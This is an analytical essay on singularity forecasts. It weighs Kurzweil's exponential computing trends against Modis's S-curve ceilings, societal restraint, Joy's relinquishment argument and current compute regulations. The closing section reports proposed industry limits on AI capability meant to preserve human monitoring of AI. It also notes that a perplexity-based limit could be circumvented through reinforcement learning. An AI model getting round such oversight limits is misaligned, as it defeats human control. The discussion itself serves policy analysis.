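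The date of 2045 is harder to derive. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's forecast that by then people will have multiplied their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the threshold is hardware a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. A year's spending of a trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so it would reach that threshold once $1,000 bought computing power equal to that of the human race. The appendix's formula gives 2049 for that point, and for 2045 it gives about 24 million times all human brains for the same spending.

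AI Impacts asks why the singularity should come at this threshold when Kurzweil already expects profoundly disruptive machines in the early 2030s. The question is fair, because nothing in the equations changes when hardware reaches the computing power of a billion human races. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil writes of "millions of times" the computing power of the human brain but keeps the date of 2045. That date is better read as a rough guess at when the effects would be overwhelming than as a result of the model.

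### How much each argument depends on Moore's Law

Good's reasoning doesn't require computing to keep getting cheaper. If price-performance stopped improving once engineers had built a machine better than people at designing machines, the machine could still find better algorithms for the same chips, and its owners could buy more chips. Progress would probably be slower, and it would stop if every further improvement needed cheaper hardware, which Good's argument doesn't assume.

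Hardware affects when the process can start. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computers, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He acknowledged that he might be wrong if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, because the machines of 1992 could then have been 10 billion times less powerful than a brain, a gap of 33 doublings. In that case, he thought, hardware progress would level off early in the 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of design. One of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, however, was biological and didn't depend on better computers.

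Kurzweil's dates, by contrast, change whenever the trend does. They also depend on software. He calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expects researchers to find the right methods by studying the brain. In his reply to Modis, he cites a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. If gains like that are common, a chart of hardware prices leaves out much of what determines when machines match people.

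Chalmers thought software was the main bottleneck and that extrapolating hardware was "not a good guide" to the arrival of human-level AI. Kurzweil's figures support this. The $1,000 in the formula is roughly the price of a personal computer, but a government or large company could spend a million times as much. On Kurzweil's curve, a billion dollars would have bought 10^16 calculations per second in about 2002, when nobody knew how to write a program that could do what a brain does.

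## The case that the growth is an S-curve with a ceiling

Kurzweil's dates require computing per dollar to keep growing at least exponentially until the 2040s. Modis, who reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* for *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, set out his objections at length in his 2012 chapter. His main objection is that no real process grows like that indefinitely, because every exponential is the early part of an S-curve. He adds that some of Kurzweil's trends have already begun to slow, and that society restrains trends that threaten it.

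### Growth that uses up what feeds it

Modis uses the example of a few rabbits in a fenced field. While grass is plentiful, the population grows exponentially, because more rabbits produce more young. As they multiply, the grass runs short, and growth slows until the population reaches the number the field can feed. Modis states as a law that the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. The logistic curve follows from that law.

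He applies the same reasoning to a new product. Buyers tell others about it, so sales accelerate, then slow once most people who want it have bought it. A planner who looks only at the early years sees the same percentage growth every year and budgets for that growth to continue.

It is less clear that the law of natural growth covers computing per dollar. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis writes that natural growth requires a "species" able to multiply and a niche of finite size. Kurzweil's feedback, in which computers help engineers design better computers, might count as multiplying, but price-performance has no obvious niche to fill. Modis also says the species should be stable. He thinks an S-curve describes the Soviet Union better than the United States, because immigrants from different cultures kept changing the United States. Computing is a poor candidate by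 that standard, since engineers have replaced its basic components several times, and Modis calls microchips a "mutational" industry.

He allows one other justification, that the data already follow a large part of an S-curve closely, but his 2012 chapter contains no such fit for price-performance.

Modis gives one reason for a ceiling that is specific to computing. He expects people to stop wanting more computing power long before it reaches the levels Kurzweil forecasts, just as they no longer ask for thinner pocket calculators. That may happen one day, but spending on AI chips rose sevenfold between early 2023 and mid-2024, which suggests that buyers still want much more.

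### The sevenfold calculation

Modis then asks how much growth can remain in a trend that still looks exponential. Let X be the level of an S-curve with ceiling M, and let E be the exponential that it follows early on. The logistic formula can be rearranged as

X = E / (1 + E/M)

If X has reached a fraction p of the ceiling, then E = X / (1 − p), and the exponential exceeds the S-curve by

(E − X) / X = p / (1 − p)

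The table gives this gap at several points. Modis's own table starts at 10 percent of the ceiling.

| Share of ceiling reached | Gap between exponential and S-curve | Rise still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 5% | 5% | 20-fold |
| 10% | 11% | 10-fold |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7-fold |
| 20% | 25% | 5-fold |
| 50% | 100% | 2-fold |

Modis thinks most readers will agree that nobody could overlook a 15 percent gap between an exponential and an S-curve. The gap reaches that size when the S-curve is at 13 percent of its ceiling and can still rise about sevenfold. He describes the gaps in his table as fractions of the ceiling, but they are fractions of the level reached so far. The gap at that point is only 2 percent of the ceiling.

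He also sets a lower limit, arguing that no growth process can have a serious impact on society before it reaches a tenth of its final size. A tree seedling below a tenth of its final height, for example, can still be eaten by a rabbit. Modis's *There Will Be No Singularity* combines the two limits to conclude that any trend that looks exponential today and is about to become explosive has between seven and ten times its present size left to grow, too little to cause alarm.

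The formula is correct, but it doesn't support this conclusion. A curve that has just developed a visible gap has a 7.7-fold rise left. A curve with no visible gap is at a lower share of its ceiling, and its remaining rise could be 20-fold or a trillionfold. So 7.7-fold is the smallest rise to expect from a trend that still looks exponential. Modis's chapter also describes the figure as a minimum at one point, with "at least a 7-fold increase remaining".

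Only the seedling argument sets an upper limit, and computing is a counterexample to it. Modis lists the internet, which he dates to 1995, among the great turning points of history, so by his rule the computers of that time should have been within a factor of ten of their ceiling. But Kurzweil reports that price-performance has risen 11,200-fold since 2005 alone. A technology's impact depends on what people can do with it, and a ceiling nobody has reached doesn't affect that.

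Modis's best example is American oil. Cumulative production since 1859 grew exponentially for almost a century and then bent into an S-curve. He dates oil's serious impact from the early 1930s, when cars had replaced nearly all the horses used for personal transport. Production had then reached 7 percent of the ceiling, so a 14-fold rise remained. The example shows that a long exponential can bend, but forecasters needed later data to calculate the factor of 14. An exponential fits the figures well up to 1951, when the S-curve had reached about 20 percent of its ceiling, so a forecaster in 1932 would have seen no departure from exponential growth.

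Modis based the ceiling in his Moore's Law example on Moore's expectation of about three more generations of chips, not on the data. Three doublings make a factor of eight, so he placed the chips of the day at 12.5 percent of their ceiling. He then required his fitted curve to level off by the late 2020s. The result agrees with the sevenfold rule because he put in a similar number. He also cites the rise in the doubling interval from 12 months to 18 and then to 24 as a sign of slowing. However, House's 18 months referred to computer performance, so the only change is the one Moore made in 1975.

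### What early data say about the ceiling

Early data can leave the ceiling of an S-curve very uncertain. For example, two quantities could both start at 1 and double every two years at first, even though one has a ceiling of 100,000 and the other a ceiling of 100 million.

| Year | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,014 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 24,700 | 32,800 |
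| 40 | 91,300 | 1.04 million |
| 60 | 99,991 | 91.5 million |

After 20 years, both curves have grown about a thousandfold and differ by 1 percent, although one can still rise about a hundredfold and the other almost a hundred-thousandfold. Even at year 30, when the lower curve has reached a quarter of its ceiling, they differ by only a third. Price records for computers scatter several-fold around any smooth line, so nobody could tell which of the two curves such a record was following.

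Modis's population forecasts show how large the error can be. He fitted an S-curve to world population from the time of Christ to 2000 and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, reached around 2700. He gave the uncertainty as up to 75 percent either way with 90 percent confidence, or 0.44 trillion to 3.1 trillion people. (He also wrote that the curve had reached 23 percent of its ceiling, but the six billion people of 2000 are only 0.3 percent of 1.75 trillion.) In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), a curve fitted to data since 1950 approaches about 9 billion by 2040.

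The two ceilings differ almost 200-fold, and 9 billion is far outside the range Modis gave for the first. His 75 percent allows for scatter around the fitted curve, but not for the possibility that the population is following some other curve. He suggests that both forecasts could be right, because further S-curves might follow the present one, and cites a calculation by the physicist Cesare Marchetti that the Earth could support a trillion people. But if a new curve can begin whenever an old one flattens, a ceiling fitted to the old one doesn't limit growth in the long run.

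His error estimates come from *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994), a study of some 35,000 curves fitted to simulated data. The estimated ceiling is within 20 percent of the true one, with 90 percent confidence, if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent. A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't easily tell whether the data cover half the curve.

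John D. Cook, in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, ran a similar test with 16 random points at a time from a curve whose ceiling was 1. The software found no answer when the points stopped at 12 percent of the ceiling, close to where Modis thinks the gap becomes obvious, or when they stopped at the midpoint. With points up to 88 percent of the ceiling, its estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. The test was hard because the errors Cook added were large compared with the lowest points, but records of early computers are no more precise.

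Cook also assumed a logistic curve, but a forecaster of computing doesn't know whether growth will follow one. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow. Below that point, such curves are identical even if their ceilings differ, so a forecaster couldn't distinguish them even with unlimited perfect measurements. Modis's 15 percent gap would not appear at 13 percent of the ceiling on such a curve. The sevenfold figure therefore depends on the slowdown beginning at once and following the logistic formula.

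Something similar can happen when a product spreads through different groups of people. If enthusiasts buy first and behave differently from everyone else, forecasters can't use early sales to estimate how many other people will eventually buy it.

When fitting software does produce a ceiling from early data, the ceiling is usually too low. Modis acknowledged this bias in 2007, and to offset it he fits the same data several times with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low after ten years. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point to his ceiling of 72 percent for internet use in the United States, where use is now about 92 percent.

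Sandberg and colleagues find that early fits tend to place the ceiling at about twice the current level and the midpoint close to the present. They recommend treating this ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect growth to slow very early. Peak oil forecasters also predicted the turning point too soon, even though oil is certainly finite and production figures are plentiful. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasters announced an imminent peak while production kept rising.

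### S-curves within a larger S-curve

Kurzweil accepts that each computing technology levels off but argues that its successor continues the growth. Modis replies that the whole series has a ceiling too. He had developed the idea in *Fractal aspects of natural growth* (1994), which divides a large S-curve into a chain of smaller ones. Each small curve begins when an invention or other change opens a new niche and ends when that niche is full. His examples include the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four phases over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, in three waves.

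The small curves are largest and last longest around the middle of the large one, and they get shorter towards both ends. Modis uses this pattern as a rule for estimating how far the large curve has progressed.

| Length of a life cycle, relative to the longest | Level of the large curve if before its midpoint | Level if after its midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 31% | 69% |
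| 0.41 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 13% | 87% |
| 0.17 | 3% | 97% |

He imagines a worker who loads boxes at a computer factory and notices that the product names change three times as often as they used to. The worker could conclude that the underlying technology is about 87 percent exhausted. A life cycle of 0.30 also matches 13 percent, but cycles shorten only in the second half of the large curve, so the worker can rule that figure out. The worker must also assume that the earlier, longer cycles were the longest there will ever be. Companies can shorten product cycles for commercial reasons too, even when the technology is no closer to its limit.

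Kurzweil's five computing technologies did not lead for shorter and shorter periods, which would signal an approaching ceiling. Relays led for only a few years, tubes for about 15, and individual transistors for about ten. Integrated circuits have lasted some 60 years, longer than any of the others. By Modis's rule, this would place computing at or before the midpoint of the large curve. Five technologies with uncertain starting dates are too few to establish that, but they don't support the view that the series is nearly exhausted.

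In Modis's account of nested S-curves, growth pauses between one curve and the next. In a regular series, the pauses last about as long as the bursts of growth. He expected a lull of about 20 years for chips. Moravec's table shows no 20-year lull between 1941 and 1997, and the pause and surge it shows around 1980 both took place within the era of integrated circuits.

Whether a lull occurs depends on when the next technology starts. In Modis's regular series, the new technology has completed 3 percent of its growth when the old one has completed about 90 percent. If the new technology is further along by then, it can keep overall growth going while the old one levels off. Vacuum tubes, for example, arrived long before relays had matured. The next replacement may not come as early, and Modis's lulls reasonably describe what would happen if it came late.

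### Whether the pace of change has peaked

Modis applies the S-curve to change in general as well as to computing. He collected lists of the most important events in history from scientists and other sources, and grouped them into milestones. Assuming that all milestones are equally important, he estimates the change that each one brought as

change = importance / years until the next milestone

so a shorter wait means a larger change. Kurzweil used Modis's data to argue that change is accelerating. Modis fits the rate of growth of an S-curve to the same data, which gives a bell shape that rises to a peak and then falls.

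The 2012 chapter puts the peak in the mid-1990s. The 2026 paper uses a shorter list of 14 milestones, from the control of fire to artificial intelligence, and puts the peak around the early twenty-first century. The two dates aren't strictly comparable because the lists differ, but the shift to a later date is consistent with the tendency of such curves to have their midpoint close to the time of the forecast.

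The fall after the peak is extrapolation. In the 2026 paper, Modis fitted the curve to the first thirteen milestones, but it peaks between the thirteenth and fourteenth. The thirteenth, the internet, has the largest change of all, because only 28 years separate it from artificial intelligence. The fit is close, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect), but it can't confirm a decline that no data point shows. Modis himself also cautioned in 2012 that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which could make milestones appear to crowd together even if change had never accelerated.

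### Kurzweil's reply and what it leaves open

In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil argues that most of the examples are irrelevant because car accidents, AIDS cases, population and GDP aren't information technologies. He says he never claimed that all exponentials continue. In his view, the number of internet users was bound to level off because the number of people is limited, so he would measure bits of communication per dollar instead. He also considers transistor counts the wrong measure and says that price-performance had not slowed in over a century.

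Kurzweil is right about the choice of measure, because Modis never tests the quantity that Kurzweil's forecast uses. By a standard measure of error, an S-curve fits American GDP about three times better than an exponential does, and Modis concludes that growth will slow from 2013. But an S-curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so an S-curve can always fit at least as well. Slower GDP growth also doesn't mean slower growth in the computing power a dollar buys.

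Kurzweil is less convincing on the nested curves. He calls them irrelevant because several technologies have already succeeded one another along a smooth exponential path. But the early part of a large S-curve would look the same. He gives no reason why the whole series should escape the limits he accepts for each technology in it.

Kurzweil accepts an overall limit. He calculates that price-performance can still improve "trillions fold", based on the matter and energy that computing requires. A trillionfold rise is 40 doublings, which would take 80 years at one every two years. He and Modis therefore both believe in a ceiling, but their estimates of its height differ by a factor of more than 100 billion. Modis has no measurement showing that the ceiling is near. Kurzweil's figure is the limit that physics permits, and engineers might run out of affordable ways to improve computers long before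 reaching it.

Fisher and Severini think Modis's S-curves deserve the same scrutiny as Kurzweil's exponentials. A logistic curve suits a quantity with a built-in maximum, such as the percentage of people who use the internet. They write that when it is applied to the whole history of technology, "the model assumes what it tries to explain". This is a fair criticism of Modis's confidence in particular ceilings, though it doesn't make endless growth any more likely.

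In his response, Vinge asked how much computing and what software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. A ceiling rules out his kind of singularity only if it lies below what superhuman intelligence requires. If Modis's limit had applied to price-performance in 2012, only a 7.7-fold rise would have remained. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, $1,000 would then never have bought the 10^16 calculations per second that Kurzweil thinks a brain requires, but about $300,000 would have. The curve overstated actual progress, so the true price would have been higher, though a large company could perhaps still have afforded it.

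## The case that society will curb the growth

Growth in computing could also end because people stop it. Modis argues that society restrains dangerous trends without anyone deciding to. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in 2000 that people should restrain dangerous technologies on purpose. That would require people to agree and act, which they may fail to do.

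### Road deaths, AIDS and nuclear power

Modis calls society a "super species" that protects itself from runaway trends. He thinks campaigners and governments mostly carry out corrections that would have happened without them.

Modis's first case is road deaths in the United States. They rose exponentially from the start of the twentieth century and, on his chart, levelled off in the mid-1920s at about 24 per 100,000 people a year. The rate fluctuated around that level for about sixty years, even as the number of cars grew and speed limits, laws and safety equipment changed. Modis suggests that a peak in deaths leads the public to demand safer roads, while a low lets governments relax the rules. The campaigner Ralph Nader attacked the car industry during a peak in the 1960s, and Modis believes someone else would have done so if Nader hadn't.

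A simpler explanation is that two trends happened to cancel each other out. Deaths per person equal miles driven per person multiplied by deaths per mile. US federal road statistics include both factors.

| Year | Miles driven per person | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 1,670 | 15.1 | 25 |
| 1966 | 4,710 | 5.5 | 26 |
| 1980 | 6,720 | 3.35 | 22.5 |
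| 2014 | 9,490 | 1.08 | 10 |

Between 1930 and 1966, driving per person almost tripled and deaths per mile fell by almost two thirds, so deaths per person hardly changed. A public that tolerated about 24 deaths per 100,000 people a year could have produced this pattern, but so could steady improvements in cars and roads.

The later figures favour the second explanation. Modis attributes the decline after 1980 to travellers switching from cars to aeroplanes, but Americans drove about 40 percent more per person in 2014 than in 1980. Deaths fell because each mile became much safer. If society had been holding the rate near 24 deaths per 100,000, drivers or lawmakers should have offset the added safety by taking or allowing more risks, returning the rate to its old level. It was still about 12 in 2023.

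Even if Modis were right about the deaths, society didn't restrain cars. People might similarly limit the harm from computers while computing itself keeps getting cheaper.

Modis made a better forecast for AIDS. Using data up to 1988, he fitted an S-curve to AIDS deaths as a share of all American deaths. The curve had a ceiling of 2.3 percent and was almost complete by 1994. Many people then feared a catastrophe, but deaths levelled off close to his forecast, before effective drugs were available. He suggests that "subconscious collective concern" may have limited the disease.

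An accurate forecast doesn't show that this was the cause. Untreated HIV typically takes about ten years to develop into AIDS, so deaths in the mid-1990s reflected infections in the mid-1980s. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that new infections peaked then at about 130,000 a year and fell to about 50,000 by the early 1990s. Gay men had changed their sexual behaviour, often through organised campaigns, and blood banks had begun testing donations in 1985. These were conscious responses to a known danger. Combination drug treatment cut deaths sharply from 1996, as Modis acknowledges.

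In South Africa, AIDS caused roughly 40 percent of all deaths in the mid-2000s. If every society has a protective limit, South Africa's was almost twenty times as high as America's, and a limit that can be that high offers little protection. Differences in infection rates and access to treatment explain the contrast without any such limit.

The third case, nuclear power, resembles computing more closely because it is an expensive technology that people can refuse to build. Nuclear energy passed 1 percent of the world energy market in the mid-1970s and at first gained share much faster than coal, oil or gas had. Modis thinks environmentalists may have been reacting to this excessive speed rather than to nuclear energy itself. Growth then slowed towards the path he considered natural. He expected opposition to fade as safety improved, even after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

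However, Modis drew that natural path by analogy with earlier fuels rather than fitting it to nuclear data, so the slowdown can't confirm that society was steering nuclear power back to its proper rate. The path also continues upward, whereas nuclear's share of world electricity fell from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s to about 9 percent in 2024.

Costs explain much of the slowdown in nuclear power. American utilities began cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, several years before the accident at Three Mile Island, because construction costs and interest rates were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Opposition added delays, which raised costs further. France's government kept building, and nuclear power grew from under a tenth of the country's electricity in the mid-1970s to about three quarters by 1990. If building too fast triggered the backlash,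 France should have had one of the strongest. Public opposition can hold back a technology, but how much depends on costs and politics.

### The population formula that reached infinity

World population is the best example of a runaway trend that slowed without a central decision. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a formula in *Science* under which population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They used 24 population estimates covering about 2,000 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

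Von Foerster started from the usual assumption that crowding slows growth. He thought this might not apply to people, who can communicate and cooperate. A larger population could farm better, build better defences against nature and so grow faster. He wrote this as

dN/dt = a0 × N^(1 + 1/k)

where N is the number of people, and a0 and k are constants. The data gave a k of 0.99, so the exponent is about 2. Growth is then roughly proportional to the square of the population, which is enough to produce a finite-time singularity. The solution is

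N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

where τ is the number of years left until the singularity. The percentage growth rate is 99/τ, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves.

The fitted date was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. That margin let von Foerster choose the day, and he picked his 115th birthday, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. Time reported in 1960 that he didn't really expect an infinite population and was using the equation as a warning.

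The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Annual growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 15.5% |

Population exceeded the prediction of von Foerster's formula for three decades and fell below it only from about 1993. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, found that the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts.

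The growth rate had changed much earlier, peaking in the 1960s at a little over 2 percent a year and then falling, while the formula required it to keep rising. Population stayed close to the curve for so long because its growth in the 1960s had put it ahead. Anyone tracking only the number of people would have noticed the change about thirty years late. A chart of computing per dollar can mislead readers in the same way if they look at the height of the latest point and ignore the recent slope.

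Some change was inevitable. Worldwide, population growth is the birth rate minus the death rate. In 1960 there were about 35 births a year for every 1,000 people. At that birth rate, growth could not have exceeded 3.5 percent a year even if nobody had died, and the growth rate given by the formula passed that limit in 1998. Much of the earlier acceleration came from falling death rates, which can't fall below zero.

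That limit alone doesn't explain the fall in birth rates, which came long before growth could reach 3.5 percent. Women had about four children on average in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. Modis argues that population policy had little to do with the decline. Only China, with a fifth of the world's people, imposed nationwide legal limits on births. Elsewhere, he thinks, rising living standards gave people things they preferred to having more children.

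He is largely right that no central authority brought about the slowdown, but he leaves out a good deal. Governments and charities promoted contraception in many countries without limiting births by law. More girls went to school, and parents who expected their children to survive had fewer of them. These are reasons couples wanted smaller families, and they don't require society to sense that the planet is filling up.

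Von Foerster wanted a deliberate population control, a "peoplo-stat" that would work like a thermostat. He calculated that birth rates needed to fall by about half and suggested taxing families with more than two children. The world's birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level without such a mechanism.

If society regulated population like a thermostat, however, births would stop falling once they balanced deaths. APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* describes a study by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who estimate that world fertility is probably below the replacement level in 2026. Of the 236 countries and territories they examined, 219 show a downward trend and none shows signs of stabilising. They expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, whereas the United Nations expects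 a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. If fertility stays below replacement, the same individual choices that prevented overcrowding will shrink the population, so it is hard to say that society is keeping it at a safe level.

The formula's long fit to history also made people too confident that a single law governed population growth. Von Foerster calculated that Napoleon, with the data of his time, could have predicted the doomsday date to within 30 years. But *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* finds that population at first grew exponentially and very slowly, and began heading for a singularity only around 1700, a change it attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The Japanese research institute RIKEN (2026) reports another change around 1950, when many European countries moved from one stable relationship between birth rates and life expectancy to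 another. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung, says von Foerster's error was to treat temporary demographic changes as timeless laws.

Some writers link population growth to the singularity in computing. In von Foerster's model, more people produce better technology, which supports more people. Alexander's *1960* (2019) argues that the population slowdown cancelled the singularity by breaking this loop, and that AI could restore it by turning money into researchers. Slowing one input to growth may therefore fail to slow growth itself if another input can replace it.

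### What would count against self-regulation

Modis's theory is difficult to disprove because he can explain almost any outcome. If deaths stay near a certain level, he says society is regulating them, and if they fall far below it, he credits a change in travellers' habits or a new drug. If a campaigner succeeds, he says someone else would have done so anyway.

The theory is testable only if its defenders state in advance which quantity society will limit, at roughly what level and by when. Modis did this for AIDS, which makes that case more valuable than the others even if his explanation of it is weak. Without a stated limit, defenders can count every trend that eventually turns as a success. American deaths from drug overdoses, for example, rose from about 6 per 100,000 people in 1999 to about 32 in 2022, well above the supposed limit for road deaths, before declining. Overdoses had killed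 about a million people by the time the rate fell, but a defender could still treat the decline as self-regulation.

Modis names no such limit for computing. If most people wanted slower progress for ten years and price-performance still rose 49 percent a year, that would be strong evidence against the idea that society automatically restrains growth. A slowdown would be weaker evidence for his view, since engineers might have run out of affordable improvements. The clearest sign of social restraint would be companies declining to make faster or cheaper chips that they knew how to make and could sell at a profit.

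Kurzweil objects that Modis's cases aren't information technologies, but that doesn't explain why people couldn't restrain an information technology if they thought it dangerous enough. The restraint would probably have to be deliberate, because cheaper computing doesn't directly hurt the people who buy it the way a car crash or an infection hurts its victims.

### Joy's case for giving up dangerous technologies

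Joy, Sun's chief scientist, had helped design three families of microprocessor. A conversation with Kurzweil in 1998 alarmed him. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) accepted Kurzweil's expectation of rapid progress but drew the opposite conclusion from it. He had thought Moore's Law might last only until about 2010, but research on circuits made from single molecules persuaded him that it could continue for another 30 years. By 2030, he wrote, machines could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is 20 doublings, or one every 18 months.

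Joy mainly feared that engineered germs or microscopic robots could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also thought individuals and small groups could build these things with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large factories. Defences seemed to him too slow, and in some cases as dangerous as the threat. He concluded that people should give up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

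He cited as a precedent the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by international treaties banning biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He also described a failed attempt in 1946, when the United States proposed putting nuclear weapons work under international control. The plan collapsed and an arms race followed.

The biological weapons treaty is a weaker precedent than Joy suggests. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme, and the treaty has no system of routine inspections. Joy recognised that checking compliance would be difficult. Governments could detect radioactivity from nuclear tests and separate military from civilian work fairly well, but companies would be developing the new technologies for ordinary customers. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and a code of ethics that would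 lead scientists to report violations. He accepted that people would lose some privacy and freedom as a result.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed that the dangers were real but objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that abandoning biotechnology would deny treatments to people with cancer and other diseases, and that nanotechnology had no central project to close, because it came from many separate efforts to make things smaller. He also argued that a country or company that withdrew from technological progress would ruin itself economically, and that a broad ban would drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it.

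Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment. He supported a proposed rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also liked a design in which such machines must get their copying instructions from a secure central computer, so that they can't reproduce on their own. He compared this approach to how people handle computer viruses, which they contain with protective software while continuing to use computers.

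The disagreement is about how broad a restriction can be and still work. Kurzweil's warning about underground research is strong for work that needs only knowledge and a small laboratory, but much weaker for advanced chips. A modern chip factory costs billions of dollars and depends on specialised machines from a few suppliers, so nobody could easily run one in secret. Joy thought ideas were harder to control than uranium because people can copy them freely. Chips are more like uranium in this respect, while software is more like ideas, since anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it.

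Kurzweil's point about competition is more serious. A company that stops alone loses customers to one that doesn't, and countries face the same problem. Most current proposals would address this by binding several companies or countries at once.

### Restraints on computing in late 2026

None of the main restraints in force or under discussion bans improvements in computing power per dollar. The table shows what each one directly affects.

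| Measure | Status | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on AI chips | In force, with changing exceptions | Access, and total compute in the restricted countries |
| Limits on data centres | In force in some places | Total compute, mainly where it can be built |
| Legal thresholds based on training compute | In force in the EU and California | Use, through conditions on developing and releasing large models |
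| Altman and Brockman's capability limits | Proposed in November 2026 | Use of compute to build more capable models |
| Amodei's proposed law | Proposed in November 2026 | Use, and the timing of new models |

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its 2023 rules restrict chips rated at 4.8 × 10^15 bit-operations per second or more. As chips improve, this limit will cover more products unless the government raises it.

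Exceptions to US chip export controls have changed with politics. Transformer's *A federal AI backstop is not as insane as it sounds* reported in November 2025 that the White House had blocked exports to China of the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's latest chips. A month later, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell an older chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the government began considering such sales case by case.

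Export controls don't change the most computing power a dollar can buy, because the chips remain on sale elsewhere. Chinese buyers may get less computing per dollar if they have to use worse chips or buy from smugglers. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips, which could eventually add competition and lower prices.

Limits on data centres are more scattered. The city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large project in August 2025, and in the same month St. Charles, Missouri, halted new applications for a year. A 2025 Texas law requires very large new electricity users, including data centres, to be able to cut their consumption in an emergency. A refusal in one town has little effect on total compute if the developer can build elsewhere. Widespread refusals would matter more, because chips need buildings and electricity. They could also encourage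 buyers to pay for more energy-efficient chips.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report major incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start fining developers who ignored them. Transformer also reported EU plans to weaken the Act, but the proposal the Commission published later that month mainly delayed rules for high-risk uses and left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. California's law, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans.

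Both laws use compute to decide which developers have extra duties, but neither caps the size of a training run. Cheaper computing makes a fixed threshold easier to reach. If an H100 carries out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. If price-performance rises 49 percent a year, the same run will cost about $260,000 in ten years. Lawmakers would then have to raise the threshold or apply the duties to many more developers.

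### Proposals to limit how capable AI can become

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed direct limits on AI capability that developers would agree not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. Do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, reports that Pachocki expects AI to be able to speed up its own development as soon as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring improves.

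Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea by proposing a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future.

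They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

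A developer could stay within a perplexity limit while its model's abilities kept growing. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a model by rewarding good results, and can make it better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

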